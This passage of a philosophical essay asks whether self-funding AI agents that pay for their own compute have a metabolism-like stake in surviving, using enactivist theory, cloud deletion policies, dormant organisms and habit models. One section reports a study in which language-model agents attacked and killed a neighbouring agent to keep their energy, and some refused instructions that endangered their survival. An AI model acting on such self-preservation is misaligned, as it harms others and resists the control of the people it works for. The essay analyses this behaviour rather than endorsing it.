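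He concludes that precariousness conflicts with functionalism, understood as the attempt to explain how a system operates without reference to what it is made of. This is consistent with the rule that an agent's lack of carbon can't count against it, because the definition of precariousness requires only a material that decays and a system whose own work holds off the decay. Chips and disks decay too, so a machine could in principle qualify.

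### Three kinds of fragility

In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate each with a glider, another pattern from the Game of Life. A glider has five live squares: three in a row, a fourth above the right-hand end of the row, and a fifth above and to the left of the fourth. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) explains that the same shape returns after four steps in a new position. The glider therefore crosses the grid diagonally, although no square moves.

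Systemic fragility is most naturally understood as the risk that the whole pattern will break up. Deleting the glider's fifth square is enough to break it up. Within three steps, the remaining four squares turn into a ring of six that never moves again.

Processual fragility would then mean that the parts can't continue without one another. A live square with no live neighbours dies at the next step, so no part of the glider could continue alone.

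Thermodynamic fragility is the tendency of matter to become disordered unless something supplies energy and does work. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) describes gliders as maintaining themselves in a universe ruled by "game-of-life physics". This physics has no heat or wear, so a glider on an empty, endless grid would travel forever without fuel. The rule that kills isolated squares imitates decay, but someone would have to redesign the game to make the glider work for its upkeep, for example by making live squares fade unless the pattern fed them.

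Beer and Di Paolo argue that each system's fragility depends on which of its aspects are fixed by definition and which emerge, and so disintegrate without continual maintenance. The glider's rules are fixed and its shape emerges. For a self-funding agent, the model weights, the hardware, the prices and the rule that it stops when its balance reaches zero are fixed in advance. Its customers, its records and most of its balance emerge from its activity.

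The agent as a whole is very fragile. One wrong character in an edit to the harness can stop it, and losing the wallet's key would lock up its money. But a vase is fragile too, so fragility is little evidence of metabolism.

Processual fragility is harder to judge. The legal-summary agent's running process ends if any step in the loop of earning and paying fails for long enough. Whether this makes the process precarious in Di Paolo's sense depends on what has to stay the same for the situation to be "otherwise equivalent".

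If we assume the machine stays in place and powered, the program runs without earning anything, as it would on a sponsor's account, so it doesn't depend on the loop. If we assume only that the host, its prices and the customers stay the same, the program stops soon after it stops earning. The second comparison seems fairer because the loop pays for the machine. Holding the machine fixed is like testing whether a cell needs its metabolism while someone else supplies its ATP. The running process therefore has some processual fragility. The model that does the agent's reasoning has none, because the provider runs it for other customers whether or not this agent exists.

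Even a running program has no general tendency to degrade while its machine has power. When the payments stop, the harness or the host checks the balance and halts it. This fits Di Paolo's remark that a machine simply stops.

The rented machine is thermodynamically fragile, but others do almost all the work that counters its decay. Its working memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge that soon leaks away, so circuits in the machine rewrite these charges many times a second. The circuits do this for every program on the machine, and the host replaces worn-out disks whether or not this agent pays rent.

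### A month at zero balance

We can find out what the agent's activity maintains by stopping it for a while. Suppose the agent's balance reaches zero on 1 June and the harness shuts it down, but the host keeps its files. On 1 July, a former customer sends $20 to its wallet.

| Part | Condition on 1 July | What it takes to resume |
|---|---|---|
| Running process | It ended on 1 June | The harness starts a new one |
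| Rented machine | The lease has lapsed and another customer may have the hardware | A new lease |
| Customers | They have missed their summaries and many have gone elsewhere | Finding new work |
| Model weights | The same, and in use by others all month | Nothing, unless the provider has withdrawn the model |
| Harness code | The same | Nothing |
| Memory and identity file | The same, but a month out of date | Nothing |
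| Wallet key | The same | Nothing |

The harness then runs its loop as it did on 31 May. Unless the prompt includes the date, the model cannot detect that a month has passed. *Glamour muscles* (2023), an essay on what it means to have a body, similarly argues that if you plug in a machine that has "died", "it will work just fine". The essay grants that a programmer can make a machine send increasingly urgent signals as its battery drains, and even let it adapt the signals to get a better response, but calls this caring only in a shallow sense.

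A liver cell that loses its blood supply at body temperature can no longer make enough ATP to run the pumps in its membrane. Sodium and water leak in, and the cell swells. Calcium, which the pumps had kept at a very low level, also builds up and activates enzymes that digest the cell's proteins and membranes. Within hours the damage is beyond repair. If the blood supply returned a month later, there would be no living cell left to use the sugar in it.

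Some cells last longer. In a starving culture of bacteria, many die and release their contents, and others survive for weeks or months, partly by feeding on those contents. The important difference between cells and agents is therefore whether the system's own activity was holding off the decay. Speed alone can't distinguish them, especially since data on a neglected disk also degrades eventually.

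The surviving bacteria stay alive by using the little food they find to repair themselves and keep their membranes working. The agent's activity did not preserve its files in this way, since they lasted as well in June, when the agent did nothing, as in May, when it worked every day. The files were probably safer in June, because a running agent can overwrite its memory or introduce an error into its code.

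The loss of customers is the best evidence on the other side. The agent's daily work had kept them, and they left in June because it had stopped serving them. Someone who counts the agent's trade as part of the agent could therefore say that part of the agent is precarious, since it began to be lost when the agent's activity ended.

But a bakery that closes for a month also loses regular customers, and its trade isn't considered a metabolism. Losing customers also doesn't damage the agent itself. On 1 July it can summarise a lease as well as before and needs only a paying customer, whereas a liver cell can't do anything after a month without blood.

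### Seeds, spores and frozen embryos

Some organisms can stop and start again, as an agent can, and frozen embryos are one example. In 2016 Megumu Tsujimoto and colleagues reported reviving two tardigrades, tiny eight-legged animals, from moss that had spent thirty years in a freezer. Tardigrades can also survive drying out, and they show hardly any measurable metabolism while dry. Date seeds about 2,000 years old have germinated.

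Theories of life disagree about what happens in the meantime. Boden says that seeds and spores may keep up minimal chemical activity even after centuries in the ground. But if biochemists found that metabolism sometimes stops completely, she would accept that living things can survive the interruption. She points out that people already speak of "suspended animation" and don't call a spore dead while it can still metabolise in suitable conditions.

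Maturana and Varela allow no interruption of autopoiesis. They explain an organism's unity by its self-production, so a break in self-production ends the organism, which they call "death". If a tardigrade's self-production really stops when it dries, then the animal died and a new individual walks away when the rain comes. They could avoid this by holding that some self-production always continues, but biochemists would have to check that. Boden's view seems more reasonable, since the revived animal has the body that the earlier animal grew.

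If Maturana and Varela are right, an autopoietic agent could not survive a shutdown, and the agent that starts on 1 July would be a new one with its predecessor's files. On Boden's view, an agent can be dormant, but only if it had a metabolism to suspend. A spore counts as alive because of what it will do in warm, wet soil. So dormancy removes one objection to the analogy between paying and metabolising but isn't evidence for it.

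A dormant tardigrade has lost nearly all its water, and a frozen embryo is at about −196°C. The reactions that would destroy them need water or warmth, so they stop or nearly stop along with the reactions that would maintain them. But Di Paolo defines precariousness by what would happen without that maintenance in an otherwise equivalent situation. If someone warmed the embryo to body temperature but blocked its metabolism with a poison, it would decompose. Its processes are therefore still precarious in Di Paolo's sense, and the cold only postpones the consequences.

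The agent's shutdown involves no such change in conditions. The files can stay on the same disk in the same room at the same temperature and remain intact. In this respect they are like the frozen embryo even while the agent is running.

Some agents are designed to spend most of their time in this state. Cloudflare's *Long running agents* describes agents that hibernate, keeping their saved state but using no computation, until something like a web request wakes them. One example is dormant 99% of the time, so it would be active for about 14 minutes a day. Between requests, its files are the same as they would be if its money had run out. The only difference is whether the host will run it when the next request arrives. A sleeping mouse, by contrast, still uses energy to pump ions and replace proteins, and it would die if these processes stopped.

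Many organisms also do a lot of work to become dormant. When food runs short, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can spend several hours building a spore with a tough coat, and the mother cell that builds it bursts at the end. An agent could similarly use its last few cents to copy its files to cheap storage and leave instructions for restarting it. That would be a real similarity, but preparing oneself can't be essential to dormancy, since a clinic prepares embryos for freezing.

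A seed's DNA accumulates damage in storage, and when the seed takes up water, its enzymes repair some of the breaks before it grows. A restarted agent usually has nothing to repair. If one of its files has been damaged, the host usually restores a backup.

### When the host deletes the files

The agent got through June so well only because its host was patient. Cloud companies' rules for customers who run out of credit vary widely. Under VESSL Cloud's *Credit exhaustion policy*, the company pauses customers' workspaces when their credit reaches zero and permanently deletes them if no credit arrives within 24 hours. Since July 2026 it has kept data in separate storage for up to 30 days. HashiCorp's *What happens when my HCP trial credits run out* gives no grace period for trial clusters, and the company can't restore a deleted cluster.

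Of two other companies, one deletes an unpaid customer's data within a month and the other keeps it longer. IP ServerOne's *Will my data be deleted when my cloud credit reaches 0?* says that the company deletes an unpaid machine and its snapshots after 14 working days. The company also deletes the records that connect a web address to the service, so customers could no longer reach the agent at its old address. Convoy keeps suspended customers' data for 60 days and gives a final seven-day warning before deleting it. The agent that returns on 1 July would find its machine and snapshots gone at IP ServerOne, but its data would still be intact at Convoy.

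E2B promises in *Sandbox lifetime* to keep paused machines indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit, but this rule covers pausing, not unpaid bills. BuildOrDie, a platform built for self-funding agents, gives the owner 24 hours to rescue an agent with a deposit, according to its *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*. If the owner doesn't, the platform gives up the machine and keeps a memorial profile.

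If the host deletes the only copy of the agent's memory and key, nobody can restart that agent. *Time Without Death* (2026) says that machines lack irreversibility "by default", because people can save their state and return to it, but people can change that default. Athaliana, an independent researcher, is seeking funds for PetriLabs, an experiment in which agents would "die permanently when broke". *Time Without Death* describes the ability to switch finitude on or off as useful for research, since an experimenter can compare how agents behave with and without it, which nobody could do with people.

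Permanent deletion is much closer to death for an agent than a month's pause is. But a rule causes the deletion, and people disagree about whether that matters.

One answer is that the cause makes no difference. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls an agent mortal if it constantly faces the possibility of changing to a state from which it can't recover. The definition applies whatever causes the change. A mouse dies whether it starves or an owl eats it, and the owl isn't a process of decay in the mouse, just as the deletion rule isn't one in the agent.

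The rule also has a physical reason. Disks take up space, use power and wear out, so someone has to pay to keep old files. GitHub, for example, charges for storing snapshots of stopped sessions in its cloud service. Conway Research's appeal to "physics" is fair to that extent.

The other answer is that the cause matters a great deal, because the agent's files would last after it stopped working if nobody deleted them. The same agent, with the same code and balance, is mortal at one company and not at another, and a company can change this by editing its policy.

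If a host announced that it would keep every customer's files free of charge forever, its agents would no longer face permanent deletion for non-payment, even though nothing about how they work had changed. No announcement could free mice from their need for food. Similarly, if a city executed debtors, its citizens would need money to stay alive there, but their bodies would work as they did before.

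Both answers are partly right. Deletion can end an agent permanently, and so can a fire in the data centre. But precariousness also requires that the system's parts would run down without its own activity. The body threatened by the owl would fall apart anyway if it stopped working, whereas the files would have been safe for years without the deletion rule.

An agent could be precarious without any such rule. For example, its only memory might be stored in a medium that fades within a day unless the agent's own code keeps reading and rewriting it. If the agent stopped for a month, it would lose its memory without anyone deleting it. An engineer would normally consider this a bad design, since an ordinary disk stores data more reliably.

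*Glamour muscles* suggests why somebody might still want a machine of roughly this kind. It argues that a machine can acquire traits its designers did not plan only if outside forces can alter the constraints that make it what it is. Some of those alterations will break it, so a machine that can change in this way also risks being destroyed. But fading memory alone would not bring the benefit, because a machine can be easy to destroy and still be unable to turn damage into new abilities.

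## Whether running out of money is bad for the agent itself

If a host deletes an agent's files because the agent hasn't paid, this may end the agent for good, but the ending isn't necessarily bad for the agent. When a light bulb burns out, the loss is to the person reading under it, not to the bulb. An agent that stops because it has run out of money can no longer do its job, such as summarising contracts, and so lets down its customers. Stopping would be bad for the agent too only if it had a point of view of its own from which stopping counted as a loss.

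### How a cell could have a point of view

Thompson tried to explain where such a point of view comes from in his book *Mind in Life* (2007), and restated and partly revised the account in his 2011 reply to two critics. His simplest case is a swimming bacterium. It can detect about fifty chemicals, and it senses whether the level of a nutrient is rising or falling as it swims. It keeps its direction while the level rises, and when the level falls it tumbles at random until it happens to point somewhere better.

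Nothing in the structure of a sucrose molecule makes it food. Even its ability to bind to the cell's membrane doesn't, according to Thompson. Sucrose is food because there is a cell that uses it to go on producing itself. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. By producing its own components and boundary, the cell makes itself an individual with an inside and an outside.
2. The cell lasts only if it keeps working, so events either help this work or hinder it.
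3. If the cell registers the difference and acts on it, the events have a meaning for the cell. This is sense-making.

Thompson describes three aspects of sense-making: the organism is open to its surroundings, things in those surroundings count as good or bad by its own norms, and it takes a direction in response. A self-funding agent seems to have openness and direction, because it reads its balance and looks for work when the balance is low. The dispute is about whether a low balance is bad by any norm of the agent's own.

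Thompson takes most of this from Jonas, but he replaces Jonas's "internal identity" with the self-producing network that Maturana and Varela described, and he rejects Jonas's picture of lifeless matter. Jonas thought that a wave is nothing more than the events that compose it, which made life an "ontological surprise". Thompson thinks this leaves the origin of life mysterious. He follows the French philosophers Maurice Merleau-Ponty and Gilbert Simondon, who held that even a soap bubble is a whole that one can't build up from its separate parts. The bubble settles wherever the present forces balance, whereas a bacterium changes its own conditions by swimming. On this view, things with norms differ from other matter only in how they are organized, so one can't rule out a machine with norms of its own just because it is a machine.

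Donn Welton objected that the sugar steers the bacterium as much as the bacterium seeks the sugar. Thompson agrees that the influence runs both ways, but says the organism adjusts the relationship for its own ends, as a gliding bird uses the wind. An agent that turns down badly paid jobs does something similar with its market.

In the 2011 reply, Thompson also stops equating sense-making with cognition. A bacterium makes sense of its surroundings without thinking about objects. The legal-summary agent can write a clear paragraph about its finances, which no bacterium could do, but on Thompson's account this ability would not give it anything to lose.

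The weakest step in the argument is from "helps or hinders" to "good or bad for". In *Enactive artificial intelligence*, Froese and Ziemke (2009) defend a similar view but concede in a note that it does not follow by logical necessity that a meaningful perspective is grounded in metabolism. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent a theory it makes possible. A critic can therefore consistently reject the step, but not a defender of the agent, who relies on some version of it.

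### Regulating a balance near its limit

Self-production alone gives a system only an all-or-nothing norm. All events that the system survives are equally fine for it, and if an event destroys the system, nothing is left for the event to be bad for. Di Paolo introduced adaptivity in 2005 partly to explain how things can be better or worse for a system by degrees.

He starts from the range of conditions that a system can survive, whose edge is the viability boundary. Adaptivity is the system's ability to regulate, at least in some circumstances, both its own states and its relation to its surroundings. When its states are close enough to the boundary, this regulation must have two results:

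1. The system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards the boundary from those that lead away from it, and acts on them accordingly.
2. It turns tendencies of the dangerous kind into tendencies of the safe kind, or at least moves them closer to it, so that its future states don't reach the boundary while still heading outwards.

The phrase "in some circumstances" allows for failure. A mouse that starves in a hard winter was still adaptive.

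An earlier version of the idea appears in the work of W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Ashby called a quantity an *essential variable* if an organism has to keep it within limits to survive. One example is blood sugar, which normally stays near 5 millimoles per litre. Below about 3, a person may become confused. Ashby also described a second layer of control that acts when an essential variable leaves its limits. It changes how the system behaves, at random if necessary, until the variable returns.

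An agent's balance looks like an essential variable with a limit at zero. In the worked budget, the agent loses $1.60 a day at full strength, which moves it toward the limit. When the harness switches it to the low-compute tier, it gains 16 cents a day and moves away from the limit, as Di Paolo's second result requires. If daily income in that tier were 17 cents lower, the agent would still lose a cent a day. The switch would then bring the dangerous tendency closer to a safe one without keeping the balance from reaching zero, although one dollar would last 100 days.

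The agent less clearly achieves the first result. A harness that switches models at one dollar responds to the size of the balance but not to whether it is rising or falling. Suppose a new agent holds 90 cents and gains $2 a day on the more expensive model. It is moving away from the limit, but the harness will still switch it to the cheaper model and probably reduce its income. A bacterium does better because it responds to whether conditions are improving.

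A programmer could fix this with a few lines of code that make the harness estimate the days left from recent income and spending, and switch when fewer than three remain. In the worked budget, it would switch at $4.80. If the prompt included last week's balances, the model might also detect the trend without any new code. An agent whose model tries one line of business after another until its income recovers has something like Ashby's second layer.

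The worked example shows that an agent can regulate itself near a limit, which a parking meter cannot do. With a slightly better harness, the agent would meet the wording of Di Paolo's definition. But a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery runs low also turns a falling reserve into a rising one, and few people think that a flat battery is bad for the vacuum cleaner.

Froese and Ziemke also point out that Ashby-style regulation protects the essential variables but leaves everything else exposed, including the regulator. For example, a harness that keeps the balance above zero doesn't protect its own code from a bad edit. They mention that autopoiesis has been described as regulation in which the essential variable is the system's own organization, so the regulator also protects itself.

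### Where the limit comes from

A designer can easily give a machine a limit that makes no difference to the machine. Froese and Ziemke discuss an imaginary robot, devised by Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that must keep moving on a table without falling off. Bourgine and Stewart count the robot as cognitive if it uses its sensors to stay within these constraints. Froese and Ziemke add the constraint that it must stay on the left half of the table. By the same definition, the robot would then stop being cognitive when it crossed the middle, even though crossing matters only to whoever set the constraint.

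Writing the limit into the machine doesn't help. Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hanne De Jaegher argue against putting "value in a box", or adding a component whose signal tells the rest of the system what is good. Froese and Ziemke apply the point to a robot Domenico Parisi described, which has one input for hunger and another for thirst. These inputs affect how the robot moves, but they stand for hunger and thirst only because an observer reads them that way. If an engineer reversed the thirst signal, the robot would avoid water as efficiently as it used to seek it, and nothing about the robot would make this a mistake. Another box added to check the signal would have the same problem.

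Animals have hunger signals too, so a defender of the robot could ask why those are any better than the robot's. Suppose a mutation made a bacterium swim away from sugar. It would starve, even though sugar would still be food for it. The signal would be wrong because it would misrepresent what keeps the cell producing itself.

The self-funding agent does better on this point than Parisi's robot. Its threshold for entering the low-compute tier is just a number in a configuration file, but it can be badly chosen. Frugal running costs 84 cents a day, so if a programmer set the threshold at ten cents, the agent would have less than three hours of frugal running in reserve, and a morning with little income could shut it down. The threshold can therefore be judged by whether it helps keep the agent running. It is harder to say whether continuing to run is a norm of the agent's own.

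Froese and Ziemke set two conditions for an artificial system to make sense of its world. It must generate its own identity, as a cell does by producing itself, and it must actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a viability limit. They consider it useful to study regulation with a limit that someone else has imposed, but they reserve the term "sense-making" for systems that meet both conditions and whose limit comes from their own identity.

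A provider sets the agent's prices, but that is a poor reason to say that the agent's limit comes from outside, since a mouse doesn't control its food supply either. Doubling the price of a call brings the agent closer to running out of money, much as a cold spring that makes seeds scarce brings a mouse closer to starving. The mouse's body determines how much energy it needs, and the agent's code similarly determines how many calls it makes, so to that extent the demand is the agent's own.

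A better reason is that other people decide what happens to the agent at zero. When a mouse's blood sugar falls too low, its neurons can no longer power the pumps they depend on, whatever anyone decides. When the agent's balance reaches zero, the harness halts it or the host refuses to run it, and the host could move that limit by extending credit, without changing the agent. The balance has degrees, since 80 cents is closer to the limit than $8, but they measure distance from a limit set by somebody's billing policy. So the agent can meet the condition of regulating itself, but only in relation to an imposed limit. An agent that has to earn the money to repair its own server comes a little closer to meeting both conditions, because a missed repair leaves it with a broken part.

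### The objection from evolution

A defender can reply that nobody chooses their own limits. Natural selection determined that a mouse would need glucose and die if its body got too hot before the mouse was born, much as Conway Research's programmers set the survival tiers before the first agent ran. If an inherited limit can be the mouse's own, the defender can ask why a programmed limit can't be the agent's own.

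Froese and Ziemke seem to invite this objection, since they say that an evolutionary algorithm can impose a limit just as a designer can. Such an algorithm makes varied copies of candidate programs and keeps those that score best on some measure. But an experimenter writes the measure and runs the copying, and the candidates do nothing to stay in existence. Natural selection works on organisms that already maintain themselves and reproduce, as Thompson argues in *Mind in Life*. It shapes their limits, but it could not have started without organisms that already had limits.

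The more general reply is that only what generates the norm now matters, whatever the norm's history. Froese and Ziemke explain that autopoiesis is a test of what kind of system something is, regardless of its origin. For example, if an exact duplicate of a mouse formed by chance this morning, it would still need food by this afternoon.

Genetically engineered bacteria are a good test of this reply. In 2015 the laboratories of George Church at Harvard and Farren Isaacs at Yale reported bacteria that cannot live without an amino acid that doesn't exist in nature. The researchers had redesigned some of the bacteria's essential proteins to work only if they contain this amino acid, so that the bacteria couldn't survive outside the laboratory. People designed this limit for their own reasons, but the bacteria really need the amino acid to keep producing themselves. The reply is right about this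 case. It also implies that the agent can't be ruled out just because people designed it.

Another kind of engineered bacterium is a difficult case. It carries a gene for a poison, and a chemical in its growth medium keeps the gene switched off. If the bacterium escapes, it no longer gets the chemical and poisons itself. The trigger is arbitrary, since the engineers could have chosen a different chemical, but the cell's own machinery kills it. A harness that halts the program when the balance reaches zero looks very similar. If "generated now" means only that the system itself applies the limit, then the bacterium, the program with its harness, and a kitchen timer that switches itself off all qualify.

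The missing chemical is bad for the bacterium because, without it, the poison wrecks the processes by which the cell maintains itself. The halt command doesn't wreck any such process in the agent, because its files never depended on its activity and somebody can start the program again. So the agent's main problem is not that the threshold in its configuration file is arbitrary. An arbitrary trigger can matter a great deal to something that already has a stake in continuing, and the same threshold could kill a system that produced and repaired itself.

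The reply also doesn't cover everything that looks like a norm in biology. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it enters fresh water, breaks down its own muscles on the way upstream, spawns, and dies. Reaching the spawning ground counts as success for a salmon even though it doesn't help the salmon survive. The history of its ancestors explains why much better than its present chemistry does. Some philosophers therefore hold that a trait's purpose is whatever natural selection favoured it for.

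Someone who thinks running out of money is bad for the agent might prefer a theory that bases function on a history of selection, since it doesn't mention metabolism. If people kept copying the harnesses that earned the most, then earning might become the harnesses' function, and one that lost money would be malfunctioning. But malfunction is different from harm. A salmon that dies after spawning has done what selection shaped it to do, so functioning properly can be bad for the organism. A history of selection could therefore show that an agent with no money is malfunctioning without showing that this is bad for the agent.

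### What survival experiments can show

An agent's efforts to stay in business might seem to show that running out of money is bad for it. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) tested how language-model agents behave when they depend on a resource by placing them on a 30-by-30 grid with patches of energy. An agent used two units of energy to move and one to stay put. An agent with none left counted as dead and was removed from the simulation. The prompts described the surroundings and the available actions but did not tell the agents to survive.

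In the harshest version, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no other energy on the grid. An agent that stayed still could last 20 steps. It could also share energy with the other agent, or attack it, killing it and taking its energy. The researchers ran these trials with their default prompt and again with a prompt that presented the situation as a game.

| Model | Trials with an attack, default prompt | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt | Trials with sharing, default prompt | Trials with sharing, "game" prompt |
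|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One agent sent its neighbour the message "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

The samples are very small. The reported percentages and spreads fit six trials per condition, so GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other. If the wording made no difference, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The models are from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

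Still, the design helps identify the source of the behaviour. Running out of energy did not harm the models, since the energy was only a number in a simulation, but some agents wrote about survival and killed to survive. A self-funding agent's anxious messages are therefore poor evidence that running out of real money would be bad for it, since a simulated balance can produce the same messages.

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the behaviour to pre-training, in which a model learns to predict mostly human text. This seems the most likely source, since that text is full of creatures that want to live. The effect of the "game" prompt, if it is real, also supports this explanation, because the energy rules were the same under both prompts. A defender could say that people also act differently when they believe that something is only a game. But a starving man who is persuaded that it is a game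 is still starving, and his body will soon affect what he does, whatever he believes.

A second experiment tested whether agents would follow an instruction that put their survival at risk. The researchers told agents to fetch a treasure. In some trials the route was safe, and in others it crossed a zone of lethal poison. GPT-4o complied every time when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it crossed the poison. Two other models showed the same drop. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro complied every time on both routes.

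The refusals are hard to interpret. An agent that expects to die in the poison also expects not to bring back the treasure, so it might refuse because the plan looks hopeless. The three models that always complied scored only 6.7 for progress through the poison, compared with about 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that they died partway. Self-funding agents raise the same difficulty. An agent with almost any task has a reason to avoid running out of money, because it couldn't finish the task, and it has this reason whether or not stopping would be bad for it.

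### A test with a false balance

One could learn more by separating what the agent is told about its money from the money it has. The host keeps the record that decides whether the agent runs. The harness and the model see only a copy of the figure, which an experimenter could intercept and change. Using the numbers in the worked budget, and a threshold of one dollar, the tiers should produce these results:

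| Real balance | Displayed balance | What the agent does | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0.80 | Switches to the cheap model and looks for work | It keeps running, with $20 it doesn't use |
| $0.80 | $20 | Works at full strength | It stops after about 12 hours |

The model might do better than the tiers. It could add up its recorded payments, detect a mismatch with the display, and make a small purchase to check. This would show that the agent tracks its real balance in more than one way, which would make it better at regulating itself. But it wouldn't show that running out of money is bad for the agent, since an accountant who finds an error in a client's books has shown the same skill and wouldn't go bankrupt if the client did.

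The fact that a false display can fool the agent doesn't show that it has no stake, since animals are easy to fool in the same way. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which the brain uses to gauge how much fat the body has stored. Mice of one mutant strain can't make working leptin, so their brains respond as if their fat stores were empty, however fat they are. They overeat and become obese, and injections of leptin reduce their appetite.

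The half of the test that hides a real shortage behind a reassuring display is more informative. If an experimenter gives a mouse leptin and withholds food, the mouse may look for food less eagerly, but the shortage still directly causes it to lose weight, lowers its body temperature and wastes its muscles. Its cells also detect the shortage without the brain's help. As a cell's ATP runs down, a related molecule called AMP builds up and binds to an enzyme that slows the building of fats and proteins and speeds up the burning of fuel.

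Nothing like this happens to the agent. With the balance display fixed at $20, it works just as well on its last five cents as on its first dollar, until the host refuses the next charge. The shortage is in the host's records and doesn't affect the agent's parts.

A host could change this by slowing the agent's machine as its real balance fell. The agent's work would then suffer before the money ran out. Its model might detect that jobs were taking longer and drop the slowest ones, so the agent would be responding to a real shortage even if no prompt mentioned money or displayed the balance. However, the slowdown would be another rule set by the host, and a program that had run slowly for a week would be undamaged once the host restored its speed.

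## Whether habits or abstract organisation could replace metabolism

Someone can accept that buying compute is not metabolism and still think a self-funding agent has something at stake. Jonas, Di Paolo and Thompson started from metabolism because a living cell clearly exists only by keeping itself going. If something other than a metabolism can also exist only by keeping itself going, the agent might have that instead.

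Di Paolo himself has proposed habits as a candidate. He belongs to the enactive school, which holds that a mind arises more from what a being does in its surroundings than from calculations over an inner picture of them. Egbert and Barandiaran (2014), in *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, quote his suggestion that engineers could give robots "the mechanisms for acquiring a way of life", meaning habits, without giving them life. Instead of a living body, such a robot would only have to preserve a way of behaving that would disappear if the robot stopped behaving that way.

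### Habits that last by being repeated

Egbert and Barandiaran explain their simulated robot by comparison with a footpath across a field. Walkers keep the grass short, short grass attracts more walkers, and the path grows over if people stop using it.

The robot's sensor readings and motor settings at any moment define a point in a space of possible states. As the robot moves about, its controller leaves records, or "nodes", at points it passes through. Each node stores its position, the way the state was changing there, and a weight w. When the robot returns to a similar state, the nearby nodes push its motors to change as they did before, and the heavier nodes push harder. The weight changes according to

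dw/dt = −1 + 10d

where d is 1 when the robot's state exactly matches the node's position, and falls almost to zero a short distance away. A node therefore gains 9 units of weight per unit of time while the robot is exactly there, and loses 1 while the robot is elsewhere. To keep its weight, it needs the robot there about a tenth of the time.

A node's influence is 2/(1 + e^(−0.0025w)), where w is its weight. A new node has a weight of zero, so its influence is 1. If the robot never comes back, the influence halves after about 440 units of time and falls to about 1% after 2,000.

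In one experiment by Egbert and Barandiaran, a fixed rule steered the robot towards a light for the first 100 units of time, and then the nodes steered it. They moved the robot to a random place every 50 units, but it kept approaching the light for longer than unused nodes would have stayed effective. When the fixed rule also made the robot wiggle, it kept wiggling after the nodes took over.

In another experiment, Egbert and Barandiaran did not train the robot. They started its controller with 5,000 nodes from random walks through the space of states. The robot still settled into repeated routes, which they sorted by eye into five kinds. On one route, it moved around the light in a square with rounded corners. Some habits lasted indefinitely, but others caused their own end. One robot turned in a tight loop that brought it slightly closer to the light each time, until it reached states where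 other nodes determined its movement.

Egbert and Barandiaran warn against identifying the habit with the nodes, because the habit also includes the repeated behaviour and the surroundings that make that behaviour possible. If something stopped the robot from behaving this way, the nodes would fade and the habit would end. This is very close to what Di Paolo means by precariousness. *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network* accordingly treats a habit as roughly the behavioural counterpart of the self-producing cell.

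Habits could also supply norms. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* points out that people often prefer one of several equally effective ways of doing something because it is their habit. This preference helps preserve the habit, and the explanation doesn't need to mention metabolism.

The fading in the simulation is only a programmed rule. If a programmer deleted the "−1" from the equation, unused nodes would last for ever, much as an agent's files would if the host dropped its deletion policy. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that their simulation contains no thermodynamics. This is an objection to the simulation more than to the proposal, since a real robot could store its habits in a material that changes with use and fades when the habits aren't exercised.

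It is also unclear whether the stake in a habit's survival would belong to the habit or to the agent that has it. Egbert and Barandiaran note that a habit can harm its "host", and smoking is an example. An agent that habitually turns down small jobs might keep the habit but lose its server. Egbert and Barandiaran also leave open whether a single habit is enough for genuine agency or whether it takes a set of habits that regulate one another.

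Still, the proposal has an advantage over the agent's balance as a source of stakes. In *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2022) complain that almost anything can count as solving a problem; even a bottle lid solves the problem of spills. They want robots that have problems of their own, and a habit has one because it persists only if it leads the robot to repeat it. Covering a server bill is a problem that the agent's makers chose for it. Keeping up a way of working that it could lose through neglect would be a better candidate for a problem of the agent's own.

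### Is the identity file a habit?

The identity file, SOUL.md, which Conway Research describes as the automaton "writing who it is becoming", is the obvious place to look for such a way of working. The legal-summary agent seems to have been forming a habit when it called itself a specialist in tenancy law, took tenancy jobs and then refined that description.

We can test whether the identity file depends on use by leaving the agent running but stopping it from acting on the file's description. Suppose the agent gets no more tenancy work and spends six months summarising employment contracts. In Egbert and Barandiaran's simulation, nodes gradually lose their influence if the robot doesn't revisit them, but the agent's line about deposit disputes still goes into the prompt unchanged after six months. The model may well detect the mismatch and trigger a rewrite, but the line would then disappear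 because of an edit rather than disuse, so the identity file is a stored text.

The protections around the agent's description of itself also make it less like a habit. According to Conway Research, the harness uses git, a program for tracking changes to files, to keep earlier versions of whatever the agent modifies. If the agent overwrites the description, somebody can recover the old one years later, even though the agent did nothing to preserve it. The creator also has the right to audit every change. The constitution and the core laws, which the agent can't edit, are even less like habits because nothing the agent does affects them.

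Other agents also use a file called SOUL.md. Nous Research's *use soul with hermes* explains that the harness of its Hermes agent reads the file at the start of a session and puts it first in the prompt. Hermes doesn't overwrite an existing file, and if the file is missing or empty, it uses a built-in default identity. So the description survives without use, and if someone deletes it, the agent gets a standard replacement, whereas a person who gives up a habit doesn't automatically acquire another.

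The agent's recent history contains a better candidate. Suppose the harness puts the last 20 summaries into each prompt, and all of them happen to begin with a list of deadlines. No file contains an instruction to write this list. The model includes it because language models tend to continue patterns in their prompts. Suppose also that the model includes the list whenever at least 10 of the 20 summaries have it.

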